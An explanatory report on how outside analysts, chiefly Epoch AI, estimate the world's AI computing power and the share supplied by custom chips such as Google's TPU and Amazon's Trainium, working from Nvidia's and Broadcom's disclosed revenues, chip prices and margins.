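# Custom AI chips and outside estimates of the world's AI computing power

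## What is the AI compute stock, and how much of it runs on custom chips?

Companies train and run AI models on specialized processors called AI accelerators, which perform the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions required. Most accelerators are merchant chips, which the designer sells to many buyers. Nvidia dominates that market with its GPUs (graphics processing units), well ahead of AMD and China's Huawei. The rest are custom chips, which a company designs mainly for its own data centers, usually with outside help. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the largest such programs, and Meta (MTIA) and Microsoft (Maia) have smaller ones. Engineers often call custom chips ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), while Broadcom, which helps produce several of them, calls them XPUs.

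The combined power of the world's AI chips limits how many large models companies can train and how heavily people can use them, so forecasters and governments want to know how much there is. No official register records it. Outsiders can estimate fairly well how much computing power Nvidia has sold from its quarterly accounts, but Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips rather than selling them, so they report no comparable sales. By the best public estimates, custom chips supplied about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

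### What the figures count

The AI compute stock is the total computing power of all accelerators delivered and still usable at a given date. It is easy to confuse with the flow of deliveries over a quarter or a year, because both have multiplied every year. Growth has been so fast that about two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 had arrived during that year. Because recent deliveries make up most of the stock, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the main open database of such estimates, does not subtract chips that their owners have retired.

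A delivered chip does no work until someone installs, connects and powers it, so delivered compute is best read as a ceiling on operating compute. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are ready to install, whether or not a data center has switched them on, but the evidence differs by designer. Its Google figures follow Broadcom's production, whereas Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", which Epoch AI notes could mean delivered or already running. The lag between delivery and operation depends on buildings and electricity. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that the company could ship significantly more chips but that he wondered whether customers would deploy them on time.

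Chips also differ too much in power for a simple count to mean a great deal. Estimators therefore convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. They take the peak number of 8-bit operations per second on each chip's specification sheet, divide it by the H100's, and multiply by the number of chips:

compute in H100e = sum over chip models of (number of chips × peak operations per second ÷ H100's peak operations per second)

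Google's TPU v7, which entered production in late 2025, provides about 2.3 H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power. A smaller number of chips can provide more computing power than a larger number of weaker ones. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 388,000 of the small TPU v5e in the last quarter of 2023, equivalent to 77,000 H100e, and about 51,000 of the v7 in the third quarter of 2025, equivalent to 119,000 H100e.

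These estimates rely on paper specifications, but chips with the same peak arithmetic can differ in memory, in how fast data moves in and out of that memory, and in how mature their software is. Epoch AI notes that the conversion works best for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic. Running finished models (inference) often depends more on memory speed. Using an index of inference performance, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Custom chips' share in H100e is therefore a share of peak arithmetic, and their share of useful work could be higher or lower.

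### From designer to data center

Nvidia designs its own chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, manufactures them. TSMC makes the processor dies on silicon wafers, then uses a packaging process called CoWoS to join them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a few specialist suppliers. Nvidia sometimes sells the finished chips in complete servers, but more often sells them through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro or directly to cloud companies. These sales happen near the end of the supply chain, at close to the final price, and Nvidia reports the revenue every quarter with some commentary on which models sold.

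Google's supply chain has an extra company, Broadcom. Google designs the TPU's architecture, and Broadcom turns it into a physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Google does not disclose how many it buys. Publicly, the purchases appear only within Broadcom's "AI semiconductor revenue", a single figure that combines custom chips for several customers with networking equipment. That revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter ending August 2, 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026).

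Amazon does more of the work in-house through Annapurna Labs, the chip designer it owns. Its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU. Their accounts therefore contain little information about Trainium, and Amazon's own occasional statements are the best evidence.

| Stage | Nvidia GPU | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium | Public evidence |
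|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Nvidia | Google | Annapurna Labs (Amazon) | Specifications, launch dates |
| Physical design, ordering | Nvidia | Broadcom | Annapurna Labs with Marvell and Alchip | Design partners' accounts |
| Processor dies | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | Reported wafer prices and allocations |
| Memory | HBM suppliers | HBM suppliers | HBM suppliers | Reported memory prices |
| Packaging | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC's packaging revenue, analysts' capacity estimates |
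| Sale of the chip | Nvidia to cloud companies and server makers | Broadcom to Google | None; Amazon keeps the chip and rents out its use | Nvidia's revenue and rare unit counts; Broadcom's revenue |
| Data center | Many owners | Mostly Google | Amazon | Capital spending, power use, satellite images, company statements |

The middle of the table is the same for all three designers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes estimates of how much of the world's advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM each designer uses. These estimates provide a second way to count custom chips that barely appear in sales figures.

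Revenue is also a poor guide to relative size. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B200 at about $37,000 and that of the TPU v7 at about $12,000. The B200 is only slightly more powerful on paper, so a dollar that Google pays Broadcom buys almost three times as much peak arithmetic as a dollar spent on B200s. An estimate of the custom share based on Nvidia's and Broadcom's revenues would therefore be far too low.

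The distinction between custom and merchant chips is also becoming less clear. Through the end of 2025, Epoch AI assigned every TPU to Google, but it plans to revisit this rule because Broadcom intends to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Broadcom's total would not distinguish TPUs in Google's data centers from those Anthropic owns.

### Who makes the estimates, and who uses them

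Epoch AI, a research group that studies the trajectory of AI, publishes its chip data and much of its code. Its databases cover chip sales, who owns the chips, which components they use and where the large data centers are. Analyst firms sell their own counts, mostly to investors and the industry. Counterpoint Research's *Global Cloud AI CPU, GPU and Compute ASIC Tracker, July 2026* (2026) covers shipments and prices of both merchant and custom chips. These sources are not fully independent, since Epoch AI takes several of its prices and volumes from analysts and press reports.

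Forecasters build on such numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the stock would grow tenfold from March 2025 to reach 100 million H100e by December 2027. That implies a starting stock of 10 million, close to the roughly 9 million that Epoch AI's later data showed for March 2025. Epoch AI says that leaders at OpenAI, at Google DeepMind and in governments are among those who trust its work.

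### Size, split and growth

In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Together those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. A more detailed table that Epoch AI posted later that month totals about 18 million H100e, partly because Epoch had raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36 percent.

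That table needs two adjustments to describe the end of 2025. In March, Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, in line with Amazon's statement. The table also covers only about the first month of the final quarter for Nvidia and Google, and none of it for AMD. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart evidently built on Epoch AI's data, gives a total of 4.5 million H100e for the whole quarter, of which Nvidia shipped 2.96 million and Google 976,000. With both adjustments, the stock comes to a little over 20 million H100e.

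| Designer | Delivered by end of 2025 (million H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 | 67% |
| Google | 3.8 | 18% |
| AMD | 1.2 | 6% |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 3% |

Google's and Amazon's chips together make up 24 percent of the stock. The true custom share should be slightly higher, because these figures leave out chips from Meta and Microsoft, which make far fewer. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon ones. The cut to the Trainium2 estimate alone lowered the custom share by about three percentage points.

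Custom chips' share of new deliveries rose from about 22 percent in 2024 to 26 percent in 2025. Nvidia's share hardly changed, while AMD's fell from roughly 10 percent to 5 percent, so custom chips have not yet taken share from Nvidia.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest hyperscalers (companies that run very large fleets of data centers), owned 71 percent of the AI compute stock at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held the most of any company, mainly because of its TPUs.

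In its January analysis, Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly deliveries since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. By November 2026 Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, had measured growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This later period excludes 2023, when deliveries grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI cannot distinguish a real slowdown from a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. If deliveries kept to the 2.5-fold trend after the end of 2025, the stock passed 40 million H100e around September 2026. A real slowdown would lower this extrapolation.

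Google's deliveries have outpaced that trend. According to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in its quarter to early August 2026. The number of chips rose about 65 percent from the previous quarter, but their combined compute doubled because the mix shifted to more powerful TPUs. If total deliveries of AI chips stayed on trend, TPUs would account for roughly a quarter of the new compute, up from a little over a fifth at the end of 2025.

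Analysts expect the shift to continue. TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis* (2026), published in July, forecasts that custom chips will gain share this year while Nvidia stays in the lead. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026), labeled "Rumor mill", summarizes a research note with a bolder forecast from the brokerage Fubon. Fubon expects Google to deploy 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs by 2028, and Nvidia's shipments of data center GPUs to rise from 8.2 million in 2026 to 12.4 million in 2028. Equal numbers of chips would not mean equal compute, and nobody can yet compare the performance of the TPU v9 with that of Nvidia's Rubin generation. Fubon's analysts also doubt that TSMC could meet Google's demand alone and think Intel's factories could make some of the chips. If they did, TSMC's figures would no longer cover all of Google's chips.

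## How do Nvidia's disclosures become a count of chips, and how reliable are they?

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has shipped by dividing the company's data center revenue by chip prices. For sales outside China through October 2025, its total came within about 2 percent of Nvidia's own count, although its figure for the newest chips was 15 percent too low. The calculation became harder in 2026 because Nvidia changed how it breaks down its data center revenue.

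### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's data center revenue covers everything it sells for use in data centers, but not its gaming and car chips. Until 2026, Nvidia divided this revenue into compute and networking. Epoch AI excludes networking, which covers the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips. Compute is mostly GPUs and the servers around them, plus a little software and cloud rental. Software and cloud rental brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue comes from hardware.

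Estimators then split that revenue by chip model, using what Nvidia's executives say about the mix when they present results. In the quarter to April 2025, for example, compute revenue was about $34 billion. Nvidia said that Blackwell, then its newest generation, made up nearly 70 percent of it. Another $4.6 billion came from the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. That leaves about $5.6 billion for the H100 and H200, from the previous generation, Hopper.

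Dividing each amount by the middle of Epoch AI's price range gives a rough count. The last column uses Nvidia's specifications, under which a Blackwell GPU is worth about 2.5 H100e and an H20 about 0.15.

| Quarter to April 2025 | Revenue | Price per GPU | GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $23.9 billion | $37,000 | 650,000 | 1.6 million |
| H100 and H200 | $5.6 billion | $25,600 | 220,000 | 220,000 |
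| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 400,000 | 60,000 |

The H20 made up almost a third of the GPUs that quarter but only about 3 percent of the computing power. Errors in the estimated mix of chips can therefore push the GPU count and the compute total in opposite directions. If an estimator wrongly assigns $1 billion of Hopper revenue to Blackwell, their GPU count falls by about 12,000 while their compute total rises by about 28,000 H100e.

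Prices are the weakest part of the calculation. Nvidia does not publish what its large customers pay, so Epoch AI builds a price range for each type of chip from press reports, analysts' estimates and models of production cost. The sources often disagree. In March 2024 CNBC reported that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later the research firm SemiAnalysis told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia had recently cut the price to between $20,000 and $23,000.

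Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because most customers buy the chips in racks of 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack with the first version, the GB200, cost $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. The bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Some of that money counts as networking revenue, and some goes to other companies that supply parts or assemble the rack. After allowing for this, Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU. It also estimated the price from the production cost, which it puts at about $6,400 for a B200. Nvidia's usual profit margins would then imply a price of $25,000 to $32,000, but Epoch AI trusts this method less because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on that chip.

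Complete servers cause a similar problem for older chips. In one breakdown, an eight-GPU H100 server sold for 38 percent more than its GPUs alone, so dividing revenue from these servers by the price of a bare chip gives too many chips. But a 2023 article estimated that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in only about a fifth of data center revenue, so the extra parts probably made up less than 10 percent of that revenue. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to cover the difference.

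In the three months to April 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) took in $75.2 billion from data centers, of which $60.4 billion was compute. The calculation below assumes, for simplicity, that software and cloud made up 3 percent of compute revenue and that every GPU was a GB300, the later version of Blackwell. Epoch AI's price range for the GB300 is $38,000 to $49,000.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
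| Data center revenue | $75.2 billion | Reported |
| Subtract networking ($14.8 billion) | $60.4 billion | Reported |
| Subtract software and cloud (3 percent) | $58.6 billion | Assumed |
| Divide by $43,000 per GPU | 1.36 million GPUs | Middle of Epoch AI's range |
| Multiply by 2.5 | 3.4 million H100e | Specifications |

The low end of the price range gives 3.9 million H100e for the quarter, and the high end gives 3.0 million. The assumption about the mix of chips matters much less here, since the count would rise by only 4 percent if 25 percent of the revenue came from the cheaper GB200.

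By these counts, Nvidia shipped only slightly more GPUs in the April 2026 quarter than a year earlier, but their combined computing power was about 80 percent higher because so many of the earlier GPUs were weak H20s.

### The test against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave cumulative figures for sales outside China through October of that year. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion and had shipped 6 million Blackwells.

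Epoch AI explains that Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs counts processor dies. Each Blackwell GPU is a single package containing two large dies, and prices and specifications usually refer to the whole package, so the comparable figure is 3 million. Mistaking the 6 million dies for packages would give a total of 15 million H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all Nvidia chips delivered by the end of 2025.

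| Sales outside China through October 2025 | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Total GPUs | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Total compute (H100e) | 11.5 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The model overcounts Hoppers and undercounts Blackwells by nearly the same number, so its total GPU count looks very accurate. Its estimate of total computing power is about 7 percent too low because each missing Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s.

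The Hopper result is also not an entirely fair test, because Epoch AI used Huang's statement when it set its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025, so the estimate partly depends on the statement it is checked against. Even so, the figures do not fully agree. Huang's numbers imply an average price of $25,000 per chip, but Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's accounts assigns about $126 billion to the same chips, enough for about 5 million at that price. Heavy rounding could explain the gap, as could some revenue from servers or from the L40, a cheaper data center GPU that Epoch AI does not count separately. The L40 is unlikely to explain much of it, since one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023.

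That makes Blackwell the more informative comparison. Rounding cannot explain the whole gap, because the model's 2.54 million GPUs contain 5.1 million dies, which Huang would presumably have rounded to 5 million rather than 6 million. Epoch AI suggests that its model may assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving about $9 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would lower the Hopper count to 4.0 million and raise the Blackwell count to about 2.76 million GPUs, or 5.5 million dies, just enough to round to 6 million. But Nvidia's comments on the revenue split were fairly specific, which leaves limited room for such an error.

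The other main possibility is that Epoch AI overestimated Blackwell prices, perhaps because more customers bought the cheaper versions than it assumed. The average price would have to be about $33,000 instead of $39,000 to give 3 million GPUs. This explanation matters more for later estimates because, if the same error persisted into 2026, the count for the April quarter would be about 1.6 million GPUs instead of 1.36 million. Epoch AI has not tried to fully resolve the difference.

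The test covers only one cumulative total, so it cannot show whether the model put chips in the right quarter or counted sales to China correctly. It also ends before the GB300 had been on sale for long. Nvidia may not release another total to test against. Huang gave this one voluntarily, and *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he resigned in November 2026, leaving the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive.

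Nvidia still occasionally gives unit figures for single customers. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Kress said that Amazon's cloud division would deploy 2 million additional GPUs between then and July 2028. That averages 250,000 a quarter, almost a fifth of estimated shipments in the April quarter. Kress did not say whether these were packages or dies, but another figure from the call suggests packages. A planned 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio would hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or 2.8 kilowatts for each. That is plausible for a package with its share of the servers and cooling, but too much for one die.

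### Who owns the chips

A count of chips sold does not show who has them. Nvidia's filings disclose any customer that accounts for at least a tenth of revenue. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the year to January 2026 lists one direct customer at 22 percent of total revenue and another at 14 percent, but does not name them. Nvidia's quarterly filings have identified such customers only by letter.

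A direct customer buys from Nvidia itself and may be a cloud company, a distributor, or a manufacturer that builds servers for someone else. Nvidia calls the companies that buy through these intermediaries indirect customers. In the same year, customers with headquarters in Taiwan paid Nvidia $42 billion, and Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of their data center purchases were for end customers in the United States and Europe. The 22 percent customer therefore may not be Microsoft, even though analysts give Microsoft a similar share.

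Nvidia's comments on earnings calls are more useful. Through 2025 it repeatedly said that about half of its data center revenue came from "large cloud service providers." Epoch AI takes these to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and takes the share to include what they buy through server makers. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia instead said its top five customers, which also included Meta, made up slightly over 50 percent.

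Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using two sets of analysts' estimates. Bloomberg estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, and the research firm Omdia estimated how many GPUs each bought in 2024. Epoch AI averaged the two, then adjusted the result for 2025.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of total revenue, through January 2025 | Omdia: GPUs bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data center revenue in 2025 |
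|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 9% |
| Oracle | No estimate | 125,000 | 7–8% |

Epoch AI adjusted the analysts' figures partly to make them consistent with Nvidia's disclosures. The analysts attributed about 37 percent of data center revenue to Microsoft, Amazon and Google combined, and Oracle probably accounted for less than 8 percent. That total fell short of Nvidia's "approximately 50 percent", so Epoch AI raised Amazon's and Google's shares by about two percentage points each. It also raised Meta's share because the company's capital spending was growing too fast for the earlier figure to be plausible.

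Amazon's and Google's shares of Nvidia's sales are the hardest to estimate, and also the most important for comparing merchant and custom chips. Both companies may have bought fewer Nvidia chips as they installed more of their own accelerators. Epoch AI thinks a fall to 5 percent or less is unlikely for either company, since both reportedly placed large Blackwell orders. It also doubts that either reached 15 percent, because that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta. There is little evidence for choosing one figure over another between those limits.

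Epoch AI then divides Nvidia's chips in proportion to these shares, giving the hyperscalers slightly more chips per dollar because they pay less than the average customer. It instead estimates the chips owned by xAI, now part of SpaceX, from the capacity of the company's data centers, and those in China from Nvidia's sales of chips made for that market.

Companies rarely publish anything that could confirm their shares of Nvidia's sales. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, which would have been about 12.5 percent of the 2.7 million that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold. Meta never confirmed that it did.

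When Epoch AI wrote its method in April 2026, it estimated that the five companies' combined share of Nvidia's data center revenue was over 55 percent in the previous year. In May, Nvidia began reporting revenue for a new category, "Hyperscale," and published past figures that allowed a better test of that estimate. Nvidia's first table put Hyperscale revenue at $105.6 billion for the year to January 2026, or 54.5 percent of data center revenue.

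That supports the annual total well, but not any single company's share. It also depends on which companies Nvidia classes as Hyperscale. Nvidia had earlier said that large cloud providers alone made up just under 50 percent of data center revenue in the quarter to April 2025. The table puts Hyperscale at only 45 percent for that quarter, even though Hyperscale should also include Meta. Either Nvidia counted at least one company as a large cloud provider in 2025 that it did not class as Hyperscale the following year, or it measured the two shares differently.

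### What changed in 2026

Nvidia now divides data center revenue by type of customer, replacing the categories that the chip count depends on. The Hyperscale category covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. All other customers fall under "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise" (ACIE), including "neoclouds," companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out GPUs.

Until then, Nvidia routinely reported compute and networking revenue separately. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives $43.0 billion for compute and $8.2 billion for networking in the quarter to October 2025. Nvidia published both figures once more in May 2026, "under the previous sub-markets." The August press release from Nvidia (2026) gives only the total, $89.0 billion, but Kress said on the call that day that networking revenue had grown 18 percent from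 the previous quarter. That implies about $17.5 billion for networking and $71.5 billion for compute, so the usual calculation can still be done for that quarter.

In November Nvidia again reported its data center revenue as a single number, $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a copy of the release, has a longer list of data center highlights but doesn't separate networking from the rest either. Nvidia also publishes a commentary by its chief financial officer and a quarterly filing, which may still give the split. Without it, an estimator has to guess how much of the $107.6 billion was networking.

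Networking's share of Nvidia's data center revenue has varied quite a lot. It was 18 percent in the year to January 2024, 11 percent the next year, 16 percent the year after and 20 percent in the quarter to April 2026. If Nvidia had stopped publishing the split in early 2025 and estimators had kept using 11 percent, their chip count for the April 2026 quarter would have been about 10 percent too high.

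The immediate loss of precision is smaller when the estimate starts from more recent figures. If networking made up between 17 and 23 percent of revenue in the October 2026 quarter, compute was between $83 billion and $89 billion, an uncertainty of about 4 percent in either direction. Not knowing the price of a GPU adds a larger uncertainty, about 13 percent. The estimate of networking's share will get worse each quarter that Nvidia gives no new figure, and it could stay too high or too low for a long time.

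The remaining compute revenue is also becoming a less direct measure of GPUs. Nvidia has started to sell its Vera CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, separately from its GPUs, and now makes inference systems based on technology from the chip company Groq. Nvidia expects CPU revenue to more than double in the year to January 2028, and cited demand for about $20 billion of server CPUs. An estimator who mistakes $1 billion of standalone CPU revenue for GB300 revenue would count about 23,000 GPUs too many. Kress said that the revenue Nvidia can earn from each gigawatt of data center capacity had risen from $25 billion with Blackwell to $40 billion with the new Vera Rubin generation, partly because Nvidia supplies more of the equipment.

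Vera Rubin adds two new unknowns, the number of systems shipped and their average price. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither figure when it reported results for the October quarter. Kress had said in August that Rubin would account for about 20 percent of data center revenue that quarter. If the forecast held and a fifth of Rubin revenue was networking, customers spent about $17 billion on Rubin compute, enough for 340,000 GPUs at an assumed $50,000 each but only 230,000 at $75,000. Every new generation brings this kind of uncertainty, which usually shrinks as analysts and journalists learn what customers are paying.

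Memory has become much more expensive, and Nvidia has also announced price increases for existing products, starting in the quarter that begins on February 1, 2027. Nvidia expects revenue to grow 75 percent in the following fiscal year, according to Wheatley. If prices rose by 10 percent on average, the volume of products sold would grow by only 59 percent. Estimators who kept using the old prices would count the difference as extra chips.

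A longer quarter can make Nvidia's growth look faster than it is. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, 12 percent more than in the previous quarter. But the quarter includes an extra week, according to TechPowerUp's copy of the release, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4 percent. Epoch AI already has to spread its counts across calendar quarters because Nvidia's quarters do not match them, and a 14-week quarter needs separate treatment.

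Nvidia no longer reports the earlier split, but it now gives a dollar figure for hyperscalers every quarter, where before it gave only a rounded percentage in some quarters. It has already changed which companies that category includes. In August it moved one unnamed company from ACIE to Hyperscale, citing a change in that company's business model, and revised all the earlier quarters to match.

The revision unintentionally exposed that company's purchases. Subtracting the first table from Nvidia's revised one shows that the company spent $29.5 billion over nine quarters. Its spending was very uneven, at $0.3 billion in the quarter to July 2025 and $8.4 billion in the quarter to January 2026. In the quarter to July 2024 it spent $2.8 billion, enough for nearly 90,000 Hopper GPUs after an allowance for networking. Few buyers of Nvidia chips have such a detailed public record, though outsiders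 can't be sure which company this is.

The same revision makes the Hyperscale category harder to use. It raised the category's share of data center revenue for the quarter to January 2026 from 54 to 68 percent, although the underlying sales were the same. An estimator who took the revised category to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle would attribute far too many GPUs to those five companies.

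On the revised basis, Hyperscale's share then fell to 55 percent by the quarter to July 2026, as sales to neoclouds and other customers grew faster. Hyperscalers may still be using many of the chips those customers bought. Kress said ACIE grew partly because hyperscalers were renting capacity to supplement their own. In the ownership data, these rented chips would count as the neoclouds'.

### Can outsiders trust the revenue?

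Chip counts based on Nvidia's disclosures depend on its accounts being correct. On November 21, 2026, AiSeek's news summary *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) mentioned an accounting investigation of Nvidia by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US rules on company accounts. It was unclear what the investigation concerned. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing and may end without charges.

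If Nvidia had recorded some sales too early, moving 5 percent of one quarter's compute revenue into the next would cut the first quarter's chip count by 5 percent but leave the total stock almost unchanged. Recording revenue for chips that never reached a customer would be a more serious error, because those chips would have to be removed from the total. Estimates based on manufacturing could help detect a large error of this kind, since TSMC and the memory makers keep separate accounts.

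Nvidia's financial ties to its customers have also become closer. Between April and July 2026, the money customers owed it rose 55 percent, from $40.7 billion to $63.1 billion, while quarterly revenue rose 18 percent. Nvidia said it was collecting more slowly because it had given certain large buyers with strong credit ratings longer to pay. It has also invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, and it guarantees some neoclouds a minimum income from part of their capacity. A GPU bought on credit can do the same work as one bought with cash, so none of this shows that the chips are missing. It matters more to forecasters, who need to know whether customers could keep buying at this rate without Nvidia's help.

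In October 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted. Any diversion would make the estimate for China wrong but would not change the world total, because Nvidia had already recorded the sale. Epoch AI does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China, so any that went there through an intermediary would probably remain in its "Other" category.

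## How are Google's TPUs counted from Broadcom's accounts?

Outsiders use Broadcom's revenue to estimate how many TPUs Google buys. Their estimate of Google's spending in 2025, about $12 billion, is fairly firm. The number of chips is less certain because they must also estimate the price of each TPU version and the mix of versions Google bought. Google's spending became harder to estimate in 2026 because Broadcom took on more large customers and began selling TPUs for companies other than Google.

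The calculation resembles the one for Nvidia, with extra steps to isolate Google's purchases and estimate their price:

number of TPUs = Broadcom's AI revenue × custom chips' share × Google's share ÷ average price

price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

Gross margin is the share of the price that remains after production costs. The table shows the values that Epoch AI's *Methodology* supports for 2025.

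| Term | Value for 2025 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI revenue | $20 billion | Broadcom's accounts |
| Custom chips' share | 65% | Executives' remarks about one quarter |
| Google's share of custom chips | About 90% | Inference from several sources |
| Production cost (TPU v7) | $4,600–$5,500 | Epoch AI's cost model |
| Broadcom's margin on custom chips | 50–65% | Executives' hints, one analyst's estimate |
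| Mix of TPU versions | Varies by quarter | Launch dates, conversations with experts |

Only the revenue figure comes from published accounts. Epoch AI gives each of the other inputs a range, runs the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, and reports the median with a 90 percent interval.

### How much Google spends

On earnings calls, Broadcom's executives have said that custom chips make up roughly 65 to 70 percent of AI revenue, and networking the rest. They put the custom chip share at 65 percent for the quarter to August 2025. Epoch AI applies that share to the whole fiscal year, which ended on November 2, and gets $13 billion in custom chip revenue.

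Epoch AI estimated Google's share of this money partly from an unusual disclosure by Meta. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was on Meta's board, and US rules require companies to disclose large dealings with firms connected to their directors. Meta therefore reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. Google and Meta were Broadcom's two main customers for custom chips that year, so Epoch AI subtracted Meta's spending from Broadcom's custom chip revenue of $8 billion to $8.5 billion, which left roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion as Google's spending.

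Some of Meta's spending may have been on networking chips, in which case subtracting all of it makes the estimate of Google's spending too low. The error can't be large, because the estimate would rise by only $1 billion even if Meta had bought no custom chips.

For 2025 the evidence is rougher. Google's capital spending grew by about 75 percent, and if its TPU spending kept pace, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion. The top of that range would leave nothing for Broadcom's other custom chip customers. Analysts' own models put the figure between $11 billion and $13 billion. The bank HSBC expected Google to account for 78 percent of Broadcom's custom chip revenue in 2026, when other customers would be buying more, which suggests a higher share in 2025. Epoch AI settles on about 90 percent:

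$20 billion × 65% × 90% = $11.7 billion

### What Google pays for a TPU

The price Google pays for a TPU is a trade secret, so Epoch AI starts from what the chip costs to make. It estimates the cost of the processor die from reported wafer prices, the size of the die and the share of dies that work. It then adds the cost of memory, TSMC's packaging, and smaller items such as the circuit board, power delivery and testing. These costs come to about $5,000 for the v7.

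Broadcom's margin strongly affects the final price. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50 percent margin, $12,500 at 60 percent and $14,300 at 65 percent. Google's $12 billion would buy 1.2 million chips at the lowest price and 840,000 at the highest.

Broadcom does not publish its margin on custom chips, and its executives have described it differently over time. In early 2024 Tan said the chips could earn a margin similar to the company's overall one, then around 75 percent. During 2025 executives consistently said the chips earned less than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55 percent. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50 percent and said AI margins would be fairly consistent with those of Broadcom's other semiconductors, which Epoch AI takes to mean 60 to 65 percent.

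Broadcom's later accounts allow a rough check of Epoch AI's range. In the results that Broadcom (2026) published in September, semiconductor revenue rose by $5.8 billion from the previous quarter, and the split that executives gave implies that nearly all of the increase came from custom chips. The whole company's adjusted gross profit rose by $5.1 billion. About $1.5 billion of this came from software, if software kept the 93 percent margin that Broadcom gave for the previous quarter in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The remaining $3.6 billion is 62 percent of the added semiconductor revenue. If margins on Broadcom's other chips held steady, this supports the upper half of the range.

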